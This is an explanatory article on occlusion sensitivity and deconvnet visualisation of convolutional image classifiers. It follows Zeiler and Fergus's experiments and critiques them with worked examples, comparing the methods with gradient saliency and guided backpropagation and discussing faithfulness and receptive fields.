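# Occlusion and deconvolution visualisation of convolutional networks: how they work and what they can and cannot show

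## What problem were Zeiler and Fergus trying to solve?

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that convolutional neural networks had begun to work very well but nobody could explain why. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* introduced two methods for inspecting these networks, which set the standard in image recognition through the 2010s. For occlusion sensitivity, they covered parts of a photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's output changed. With the deconvnet, they ran the activity of single units backwards through the network to produce a picture.

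### A convolutional classifier, layer by layer

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Zeiler and Fergus ran many of their experiments on an eight-layer network whose 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels as input, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue.

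The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a small block of weights, 7 by 7 pixels by three colours, or 147 numbers. The network places the block over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a high sum wherever a bright area borders a dark one to its right. The network repeats this calculation across the whole image, moving the filter two pixels at a time. The sums form a 110 by 110 grid called the filter's feature map. Each position in the grid is a unit, and the number there is its activation.

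The network applies each filter across the whole image with the same weights, so the 96 filters together need only about 14,000 weights. In their review of the field, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) attribute the design's success to two ideas. One is this combination of local connections and shared weights, and the other is pooling, which comes a step later.

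Before pooling, the network applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(x) = max(x, 0), to every value in the map, so negative values become zero and the rest stay the same. This nonlinearity makes depth useful, because a stack of purely linear layers only computes weighted sums of the pixels, which a single linear layer could do.

Max pooling then keeps only the largest activation in each 3 by 3 region of the map. Because the regions start two positions apart, the map shrinks from 110 by 110 to 55 by 55. If an object moves by a pixel or so, the pooled map often barely changes, which helps recognition. But the pooled map no longer records where in its region each maximum was, so any method that works backwards from an activation to the pixels has to get that information from somewhere else.

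The later convolutional layers repeat the routine with the maps of the previous layer as their input. A second-layer filter is therefore a block of 5 by 5 positions by 96 maps. Zeiler and Fergus gave the full set of sizes in the version of the paper they presented at a computer vision conference in 2014:

| Layer | Output | Grid before pooling | Grid after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 feature maps | 110 × 110 | 55 × 55 |
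| 2 | 256 feature maps | 26 × 26 | 13 × 13 |
| 3 | 384 feature maps | 13 × 13 | no pooling |
| 4 | 384 feature maps | 13 × 13 | no pooling |
| 5 | 256 feature maps | 13 × 13 | 6 × 6 |
| 6 | 4,096 units | – | – |
| 7 | 4,096 units | – | – |
| 8 | 1,000 class scores | – | – |

The first two layers also rescale activations across maps, a step called contrast normalisation. As the grids get coarser, each unit depends on a larger part of the photograph, from 49 pixels in the first layer to a good portion of the image in the fifth.

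Layers 6 and 7 are fully connected. The network strings the last pooled maps out into one list of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers, and every unit in layer 6 takes a weighted sum of the entire list. That single step uses nearly 38 million weights. The last layer produces one score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the 1,000 logits z into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000))

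The probabilities sum to one, so a class can lose probability in two ways: its own logit falls, or a rival's logit rises.

Training sets these weights automatically. It starts from uninformative values, compares the network's output with the correct label for each of 1.3 million photographs, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For Zeiler and Fergus, this took 70 passes through the data and about 12 days on one graphics card. The result is a long list of numbers that can classify photographs, with no explanation of what any of the numbers are for.

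### Networks that worked, designed by trial and error

The 2012 ImageNet competition prompted the paper. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described a network with 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers. Their competition entry, which combined several such networks, failed to include the right label in its top five predictions for 16.4% of images, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up.

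Such a margin showed that the approach worked but explained almost nothing about why. The winning design used first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels and moved them four pixels at a time. The available way to find out whether another size, such as 7 by 7, would work better was to train another network and compare the scores. Zeiler and Fergus called this lack of insight "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint, and argued that without such insight, developing better models comes down to trial and error. Five years later, Hadji and Wildes found that many researchers still used convolutional networks as a black box. They identified two gaps in understanding: what the filters have learned, and why some design choices work better than others.

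Before 2013, people who looked inside these networks looked mostly at the first layer. A first-layer filter multiplies pixels, so they could display its 7 by 7 by 3 weights as a small colour image and see an edge or a patch of colour. This doesn't work for the second layer, because a filter there multiplies 96 feature maps, which don't correspond to colours.

One way to study a unit in a higher layer is to search a dataset for the images that activate it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described the weaknesses of this method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. A researcher has to decide how many images to keep and guess what they have in common. Only part of each image may have caused the high activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

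They proposed activation maximisation instead, which constructs an input from scratch without using the dataset. The goal is to find the image x of fixed norm that maximises a chosen unit's activation h(x). The researcher holds the trained weights fixed, starts from an image of random noise, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, and moves the image a small step in that direction. After each step, the researcher rescales the image to the fixed norm, since otherwise the activation could grow just because the pixel values did. The steps are repeated until the activation no longer rises by much.

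This worked surprisingly well on small images. Erhan and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12, and nine different random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. With 20 by 20 patches the results no longer agreed, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple. This suggested that it might do badly on an ImageNet crop, which contains about 150,000 numbers, compared with 144 in a 12 by 12 patch, though the researchers hoped that it would work better with convolutional networks.

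Zeiler and Fergus objected that the method needs careful initialisation and gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to the input that leave its response intact. For example, a unit that fires for dogs in any pose has no single best picture. Le and colleagues had tried to capture invariances in 2010 by measuring how the activation curves around its optimum. Their web page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, shows a unit's optimal stimulus next to the directions in which that stimulus can vary. Zeiler and Fergus argued that this quadratic approximation around one point is too crude for the invariances of higher layers. They wanted to start from real images and find the part of each one that made the unit fire.

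### Where the deconvnet came from

Zeiler already had most of the method, developed for another purpose. In *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010), Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues proposed a way to learn features from photographs without labels. Their model runs in the opposite direction to a classifier. It treats the image as the output, a sum of feature maps each convolved with a filter, and running it means finding maps that would produce that image. Many combinations would, so they chose sparse ones, in which most entries are zero. They found these by minimising the squared difference between the reconstruction and the image, plus a penalty on the size of the entries in the maps.

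That model had no pooling. In *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) added pooling and recorded the position of each maximum. They called these positions switches. The switches let the model project a single fourth-layer activation back to pixels, and the paper's figures show the resulting parts of faces, cougars and sunflowers. This already resembles the 2013 method, but the purpose was still to learn features, not to inspect a network trained by other means.

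*Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler's doctoral thesis (2014), describes how the purpose of the deconvnet changed. Finding the feature maps took many iterations for every image, and storing them for millions of images took more memory than was feasible. Adding class labels to the training objective made the model unstable. After the 2012 ImageNet result, Zeiler moved to ordinary supervised convolutional networks and noticed that the forward pass of one kind of model was the backward pass of the other. The deconvnet could therefore be used to visualise the newer model. In the 2013 paper, the deconvnet is not trained and instead uses the filters of a trained classifier in reverse.

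Zeiler and Fergus kept the term "deconvolution" when they put the method to a new use, but the term is misleading. In mathematics and signal processing, deconvolution means recovering the original signal from a filtered one. The 2010 model attempted something similar, but the 2013 deconvnet applies a transposed convolution, which spreads each output value back over the inputs it came from, using the same weights.

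A small example shows how transposing a filter differs from inverting it. Suppose the signal is (0, 1, 0) and the filter has weights (1, 2). Sliding the filter along the signal gives 0 + 2 = 2 and then 1 + 0 = 1, so the output is (2, 1). The transposed operation spreads the 2 back as (2, 4, 0) and the 1 as (0, 1, 2), which add up to (2, 5, 2). The peak is in the right place, but its value is wrong and the neighbouring values are no longer zero. No exact inverse exists, because the signal (4, −1, 1) also produces (2, 1). A preference for sparse solutions, as in the 2010 model, would select (0, 1, 0), but the transposed operation includes no such preference. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in 2013 that the deconvnet uses transposed filters to "invert" the filtering, and in the 2014 version they changed this to "approximately invert".

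### Two different questions

Zeiler and Fergus pursue two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what kind of pattern makes a unit fire. They use the deconvnet to address this, and the answer should hold across many images. The second is which part of a particular image led the network to its chosen class. They address this by covering parts of the image, and the answer concerns only that image and that output.

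The answers can differ on the same photograph. In one of their test images, which contains several objects, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responds to human faces, while the probability of the correct class depends on the dog. This can happen because the classifier uses 256 maps in that layer, and the most active one need not be the one that matters for the class. But someone who saw only the visualisation of the faces might well conclude that the network had used them to classify the image.

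People usually answer the question about decisions with an attribution, a set of scores meant to measure how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. Overlaying the scores on the photograph in colour produces a heat map. In a linear model, contribution is easy to define. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the first input contributes w₁x₁ relative to an input of zero, and the contributions add up to the output. In a network with ReLUs and pooling, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. For example, a bright spot may matter only because its neighbour in the pooling region is dark. "Contribution" then has no single obvious meaning, and each attribution method uses its own definition.

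We therefore need to ask whether an attribution is any good, and people often confuse two standards for judging it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is about language models, but the distinction applies just as well to images. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. A heat map that highlights the dog when the network outputs "dog" is plausible, but it would be equally plausible if a program with no access to the network had drawn it by outlining the dog. If a network recognised cows by the pasture behind them, a faithful map would highlight the grass, and most viewers would think the map was broken.

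Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps accurately described what the model had computed.

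Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on a few assumptions, usually unstated. Some researchers assume that models with identical predictions reason identically, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Others assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its outputs are also similar, so the explanations should be similar too. Heat maps depend on a stronger assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse this assumption, and the pooling example above shows why it is doubtful for a convolutional network. They also think demanding perfect faithfulness is pointless, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method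 is for particular models and inputs.

There is still no good measure of that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the proxies researchers use instead rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task and the model.

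## How does covering parts of an image show what a network relies on?

Occlusion sensitivity is an experiment on the network that directly measures how covering part of an image changes the output. This gives it an advantage over methods that infer importance from the network's internal values. But how to interpret a drop in the output depends on several choices the researcher makes beforehand.

### The procedure and its settings

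Write x for the image, f for the output of interest and p for a patch of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, define the occlusion score of the patch as

score(p) = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

A positive score means that covering the patch lowered the output, and a negative score means that it raised it.

The researcher first runs the network on the intact image and records f(x). Then they place the occluder in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill value, run the network again and subtract the new output from f(x). They shift the occluder by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until they have covered the whole image. This gives one score per position. To get one score per pixel, Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, averages the scores of all the positions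 where the occluder covers that pixel. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) includes the same average in its definition of occlusion. The procedure uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier the researcher can run.

Occlusion is slow, though. A 32-pixel occluder with a stride of 8 fits into a 224-pixel row at (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions, so a full map takes 25 × 25 = 625 forward passes, plus one for the intact image. A stride of 4 raises this to 2,401 and a stride of 1 to 37,249, whereas computing the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel takes a single forward and backward pass. The slowness matters most for very large images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, describes occlusion as feasible only for selected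 tiles.

The size of the occluder greatly affects the map. According to the same review, large masks may remove several features at once, while small ones give noisy, unstable estimates. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the maps concentrate on the main subject only when the patches are large. This makes sense, since hiding one pixel of a dog's ear leaves the rest of the ear visible. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based kind of heat map, compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a picture of a cat and chooses 35 as a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That choice is based on how the map looks, and a smooth map isn't necessarily more faithful.

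The shape of the mask also affects the result. Bazzani, Bergamo and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Taught Object Localization with Deep Networks*, found that masking a segment along its exact outline lowered the classification score less than masking the box around it. They concluded that the outline survived the masking and that the network used it to recognise the object. The fill value can also affect the prediction, because a grey square adds something new to the picture.

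The last choice is which output to measure. Suppose only two classes matter, with logits of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "ball", so that the probability of "dog" is 0.88. If covering a patch raises the "ball" logit to 5, the probability of "dog" drops to 0.5 even though its own logit hasn't changed. A logit can also change a lot while the probability barely moves, if the probability starts close to 1. With logits of 12 and 2, covering a patch that lowers the "dog" logit to 8 only reduces the probability from 0.99995 to 0.9975. That patch would barely show on a map of probabilities, despite its large effect on the logit.

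A researcher can also watch the activation of a single unit inside the network instead of a class score.

### How the window spreads credit

A strip of four cells is enough to show what the averaging does. Let x = (0, 2, 3, 1) and f = x₂ + 2x₃, so f(x) = 2 + 6 = 8. The first and fourth cells play no part in the output. Now slide a window two cells wide along the strip and fill the covered cells with 0:

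- Covering cells 1 and 2 leaves f = 6, a drop of 2.
- Covering cells 2 and 3 leaves f = 0, a drop of 8.
- Covering cells 3 and 4 leaves f = 2, a drop of 6.

Each cell then gets the average of the windows that contain it:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Actual contribution to f | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Averaged occlusion score | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

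Cell 4 scores higher than cell 2, although f ignores cell 4. The only window that contains cell 4 also contains cell 3, so cell 4's score comes entirely from cell 3. The scores also add up to 20, while the output is 8, so we can't read them as shares of the output.

Windows one cell wide would give the correct scores of 0, 2, 6 and 0. This works because f is a simple sum and zero is a natural baseline for it. In a deep network, covering one pixel often changes the output so little that the scores are mostly noise, so people use larger windows, even though these spread the scores to neighbouring pixels. With a 32-pixel occluder, a pixel that the network ignores can get a positive score from anything important up to 31 pixels away in either direction.

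Recent studies still use this method. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses a 5 by 5 window with a stride of 1 and gives each pixel the average drop in the probability of the correct class, so credit can spread by at most four pixels. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study of people solving visual puzzles with AI help, uses a 20 by 20 window with a stride of 10. The researchers rescaled the heat maps to run from 0 to 1 before showing them to participants. Rescaling makes a map easier to read but removes the size of the effect, because the hottest spot gets a 1 whether covering it cut the output by half or by a thousandth.

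### Three photographs and a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus demonstrated the method on three test images. They moved a grey square across each image and, at every position, recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activation in the layer 5 feature map that responded most strongly to the intact image. They plotted the values rather than the drops caused by occlusion, so a low value on their probability maps marks an important region.

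Neither the 2013 nor the 2014 version of the paper gives the size of the square or the stride. Readers therefore cannot reproduce the maps exactly from the paper, or tell how much of an important region's width comes from the object and how much from the square.

The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The strongest feature map responds to the dog's face, and covering the face lowers both the activity in that map and the probability of "Pomeranian". For most positions of the square, "Pomeranian" remains the most probable label. When the square hides the face and leaves the ball visible, the label changes to "tennis ball". This can happen without stronger evidence for a ball, because the logit for "Pomeranian" only has to fall below the logit for "tennis ball".

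In the second photograph, the strongest feature map responds to text on a car, but the probability of the correct class depends most on the wheel. This is to be expected, because the 2014 version by Zeiler and Fergus gives the correct label as "car wheel". For some positions of the covered area, the most probable label is instead "racer", "cab" or "police van", which are all vehicles.

In the third photograph, the faces excite the strongest feature map, but the correct class, "Afghan hound", depends on the dog. Depending on which part of the image is covered, the network's top prediction is one of ten labels, including "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "ice lolly". This suggests that the correct label had only a slim lead on the uncovered image, so a fairly small disturbance would be enough to change the top prediction.

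In two of the three cases, the region that drives the strongest feature map isn't the one that matters most for the class. Zeiler and Fergus also used the activity maps to argue that their deconvnet pictures are accurate, which is a separate claim from the one about the classifier.

### Does the network rely on the object or on its surroundings?

The experiment was meant to test whether a classifier locates the object or relies on the rest of the scene. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that their model localises the objects and "is not just using broad scene context". The results for these three images support the second claim reasonably well. If the output depended only on the surroundings, hiding the dog would barely change it, apart from any effect of the grey square itself.

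The drop in output when the square covers the dog shows that the output depends on what is in that region. It doesn't show that the network represents where the region is, so "localising" is too strong a word. The locations on an occlusion map come from the researcher, who knows where the square is. A classifier that added up dog-like texture from anywhere in the image, keeping no record of position, would also have a lower output when the square hid the dog, and could produce the same map.

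Three images are also weak evidence about the other classes. Bazzani and colleagues ran a much larger test on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They slid occluders of several sizes over each image and took the position with the largest drop as a guess at the object's location. A guess counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the area the two covered together. The sliding occluder's first guess had a recall 18 percentage points below that of their own method, which also uses drops in the score but masks segments of the image and merges neighbouring ones that behave alike. So drops in the score do help to find objects, but sliding a square over a fixed grid is a crude way to use them.

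The researchers also examined images where hiding the object barely lowered the score. In a photograph of two golden retrievers, the second dog kept the score high. They suspected that the background colours did the same in a photograph of a bald eagle, because the network had learned to associate those colours with eagles.

Backgrounds contain a lot of usable information. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that models trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy on ordinary test images, where guessing would give 11%. A model trained on whole photographs might still make little use of the background.

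More recent evidence addresses Zeiler and Fergus's question more directly. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs and tested 35 existing models, including convolutional networks and newer designs. When they put the object on a plain black, white or noise background, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When they removed the object and filled the gap with plausible scenery, six representative models still chose the right class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. When they pasted objects into other scenes, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower with the least related backgrounds than with the most related ones.

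On average, then, these models rely mainly on the object and get noticeable help from the context, but this varies between classes. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists classes that several networks recognise from the background almost regardless of whether the object is there. For such a class, an occlusion map might correctly show low scores on the object. The same paper describes a photograph of a spider where the mask itself seems to have distorted the result. After the researchers edited the spider out, the network labelled the scene "spider web", but adding the mask changed the label of the surrounding regions to "garden spider".

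Occlusion can support general statements if researchers count what matters across many images. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for a network trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and bookstores. They used images in which people had outlined every object. From each image they repeatedly removed the segment whose loss least reduced the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, the walls in 28% and the windows in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstores. For a scene classifier, the "context" consists largely of objects, and these figures are far better than three heat maps at identifying which objects the network relies on.

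### Covering the same part of five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network matches corresponding parts of different objects. Nothing in the architecture links one dog's left eye to another's, but training might have produced a link. If it had, covering the left eye should change the network's internal features in a similar way for every dog.

They drew five images of dogs facing the camera at random and covered the same part of the face in each. For image i and layer l, they took the difference between the features before and after covering:

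ε_i = x_i − x̃_i

They kept only the sign of each entry and counted the places where the signs differed between two dogs, which is the Hamming distance H. Adding this up over all pairs gives the measure:

Δ = Σ H(sign(ε_i), sign(ε_j)), over all i ≠ j

For example, if covering an eye changes four features with signs (+, −, +, +) in one dog and (+, −, −, +) in another, the distance is 1. A low total means that covering the part has a consistent effect. The paper reports the results as mean sign changes:

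| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, covering an eye has a clearly more consistent effect than covering a random part of the dog. The result for the nose is weaker because its range overlaps with the range for random parts. In layer 7, the results for both eyes, the nose and random parts are practically the same. The two researchers suggested that this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. They claimed only "some degree of correspondence".

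Five dogs make only ten pairs, and each dog appears in four of them, so the pairs aren't independent. The test also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation based on position. The layer 5 features keep their positions in the grid, so a change in the upper left of the photograph shows up in the upper left of the feature maps. If the five faces fill the frame in a similar way, covering the left eyes will affect roughly the same grid positions, while random regions may fall in different places on each dog. The signs would then agree better for eyes even if the network had learned nothing about eyes. This would also explain why the differences disappear at layer 7, which has no grid. Covering one fixed position that isn't a distinctive part, such as the same spot on every forehead, would have helped separate the two explanations. The paper reports no such control, and the 2014 version leaves out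 the whole test.

Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) provided better evidence with a different kind of experiment in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*. They used a similar network and twenty object categories with hand-marked keypoints, such as a cat's left eye or nose. For each keypoint, they took only the features at the nearest grid position and trained simple classifiers to identify the part. The classifiers could therefore learn little from the part's position in the image. Features from the fourth convolutional layer gave 56% accuracy on average, compared with 20% for the first layer and 51% for the best version of SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image structure.

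So the middle layers contain information about parts. But Long and colleagues had to train extra classifiers to extract it, and their result doesn't show that the original network uses it to assign an image to one of its 1,000 classes. The test on the five dogs had the same limit, because it measured changes in features but didn't measure changes in the predicted class.

### How much of the image does a unit depend on?

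A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. The field's theoretical size can be calculated from the filter sizes and strides of the layers between the pixels and the unit. Some of that region might have almost no influence in practice. Occlusion can measure each part's influence by covering it and recording how the unit's activation changes.

Zhou and colleagues compared their scene network with an ImageNet network of the same design. For each unit, they searched 200,000 images for the ones that activated it most. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a different position, with positions 3 pixels apart. They then mapped how much the unit's activation changed with the patch at each position. Finally, they centred each map on its strongest response and averaged the maps. Averaging tends to remove details specific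 to one image and leave the region that the unit generally responds to.

The results, as side lengths in pixels, were as follows:

| Layer | Theoretical | Scene network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

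In the last pooling layer of the scene network, the measured receptive field has only about 14% of the theoretical area. Part of the reason is that pixels near the centre connect to a unit by more paths than pixels at the edge. If we stack two filters, each three cells wide with every weight equal to 1, the output is a sum of five cells with weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. With more layers, the pattern of weights approaches a bell curve, a result that *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) derives and confirms in experiments.

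Zhou and colleagues also used the measured receptive fields to find out what the units respond to. They cut out the relevant region from the images that activated a unit most strongly, then asked crowd workers to name what the regions had in common. For units in the later layers, the workers often named objects, although the scene network had been trained only with labels for whole scenes.

Altering an image to see what a cell needs in order to respond is a method older than these networks. As the same paper mentions, Tanaka used simplified images in 1993 to study cells in the visual system. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) brought occlusion back to neuroscience in a new form, using recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. The recordings cover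 about 10,000 neurons per animal and 2,800 images.

They trained two networks together. One turns an image into a small feature map, and the other turns the neurons' responses to that image into a map of the same size. Training pushes the two maps to match when they belong to the same image. The researchers then occluded the images and measured how much the first network's map changed. Their occluder blends the image into the local average brightness and fades out towards its edges to avoid creating sharp boundaries. After rescaling each result from 0 to 1, they kept the regions above 0.6. They found about six such regions per image, averaging 148 pixels each and together covering about 5% of the image.

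Wang and colleagues conclude that this part of the cortex encodes an image through a set of separate, localised features. But they ran the covered images only through the image network and never showed them to the mice, so the conclusion depends on how well the two networks agree. Given the neural responses, their system ranked the correct image first out of 280 in 37% of cases on average. That is far better than chance, but many regions could still matter to the image network and not to the neurons. Recording the neurons while the mice looked at the covered images would test the conclusion directly.

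## How does a deconvnet turn an activation back into a picture?

An occlusion map is about as coarse as the square used to make it, and it takes hundreds of forward passes. The deconvnet produces a picture at pixel resolution with one forward and one backward pass, but it needs access to the network's weights and internal activations.

### From one activation down to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus start with an ordinary forward pass. They run a photograph through the classifier and record the switches, the positions of the maxima in its max-pooling regions. Then they choose one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and pass the layer's maps to the deconvnet. On the way down, the deconvnet repeats up to three steps at each layer:

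1. Unpooling puts each value back where the forward pass found the maximum and fills the other positions with zeros.
2. Rectification replaces negative values with zero.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters in transposed form, which turns this layer's maps into maps for the layer below.

Suppose the chosen activation is in layer 5, where the pooled maps hold 9,216 numbers, all but one of which are now zero. Unpooling expands the maps to 13 by 13, still with a single nonzero value, and filtering spreads that value over a small area in the 384 maps of layer 4. Layers 4 and 3 have no pooling, so the deconvnet only rectifies and filters there. It then unpools layer 2 from 13 by 13 to 26 by 26 and layer 1 from 55 by 55 to 110 by 110. The last filtering step gives three colour values for every pixel.

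Here is unpooling on a small map with four regions of 2 by 2. The forward pass keeps the maxima, 4 and 5 in the top two regions and 6 and 3 in the bottom two. On the way back, the layer above sends down 8 and 7 for the top regions and −2 and 9 for the bottom ones:

| Row | Map before pooling | After unpooling | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 2, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 7 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
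| 3 | 0, 6, 1, 0 | 0, −2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 9 |

The 8 goes to the second row because the 4 was there. The size of the 4 has no effect, since a switch records only a position. In Zeiler and Fergus's network the regions overlap, so one position can hold the maximum of several regions. *Salient deconvolutional networks*, by Mahendran and Vedaldi, gives a formula for this step that adds up the values for such a position.

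Zeiler and Fergus justify the rectification on the grounds that the forward maps never contain negative values, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't either. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain it differently, as a way to let only positive influences on the output travel back. Rectification changes nothing at the layer where the projection starts, because the chosen activation is positive. It matters from the next layer down, once filters with negative weights have produced negative values.

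In practice, transposing a filter means flipping it vertically and horizontally. The earlier example with weights (1, 2) and output (2, 1) shows why. The middle input had weight 2 in the first output and weight 1 in the second, so it gets back 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. These weights, (2, 1), are the filter backwards.

The deconvnet skips the contrast normalisation in the first two layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried backpropagating through the normalisation instead and got only slightly sharper pictures.

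The switches come from one photograph, so the deconvnet picture resembles a small piece of that photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus note. The first pooling layer alone has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 switches. The picture therefore combines one chosen activation with a large number of positions taken from the photograph.

### The same as a gradient, except at the ReLU

A month after the deconvnet paper, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed gradient saliency. They treat the network as roughly linear near a given image I₀, so that the logit S_c of class c is approximately

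S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The vector w has three entries for each pixel, one per colour. A pixel's score in the map is the largest absolute value among its three entries. A small change to a pixel with a high score would alter the logit a lot.

The backward pass that computes w is nearly the same as the deconvnet. In a convolutional layer, an input affects the outputs through the filter's weights, so the derivative passes back through the flipped filter. In a max-pooling layer, a small change to the largest value changes the output by the same amount, and a small change to any other value doesn't affect it. The derivative therefore goes only to the position of the maximum, which is also where the switches send the signal in a deconvnet.

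The two methods part at the ReLU. Write x for the value that entered the ReLU in the forward pass and R for the signal arriving from the layer above on the way back. The expression 1[x > 0] equals 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The table also includes guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced a year later:

| | Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
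|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input x | | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Backward signal R | | 2 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Gradient | R × 1[x > 0] | 2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | max(R, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | max(R, 0) × 1[x > 0] | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was inactive in the forward pass, so it contributed nothing to the activation under study. The gradient blocks its signal, but the deconvnet passes the signal on because it checks only the sign of R. Unit 3 was active and reduced the chosen activation. The gradient keeps this effect as −4, while the deconvnet sets it to zero. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) describe the gradient's mask as using information from the layers below, the deconvnet's as using information from the layers above, and guided backpropagation's as using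 both.

A toy network with two pixels, u and v, shows how deleting negative signals can make the picture wrong. Let f = relu(u + v) − relu(u − v), with u = 2 and v = 1. Both ReLUs are active, so f = 3 − 1 = 2. As long as both stay active, f equals 2v and doesn't depend on u, so the gradient is 0 for u and 2 for v. In the deconvnet, signals of 1 and −1 arrive at the two ReLUs. The −1 becomes 0, and the 1 passes through u + v to both pixels, so the picture shows u and v as equally bright. Guided backpropagation makes the same error.

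Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient-based visualisation generalises the deconvnet, partly because it also works for the fully connected layers and the class scores. The two methods differ more than this suggests, because the ReLU rule applies again at every layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that gradient maps were well localised but lacked structure, while deconvnet pictures reproduced edges and shapes but were less localised. Nie, Zhang and Patel also found the deconvnet's pictures easier to read in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), though the pictures hardly changed when a different class was selected.

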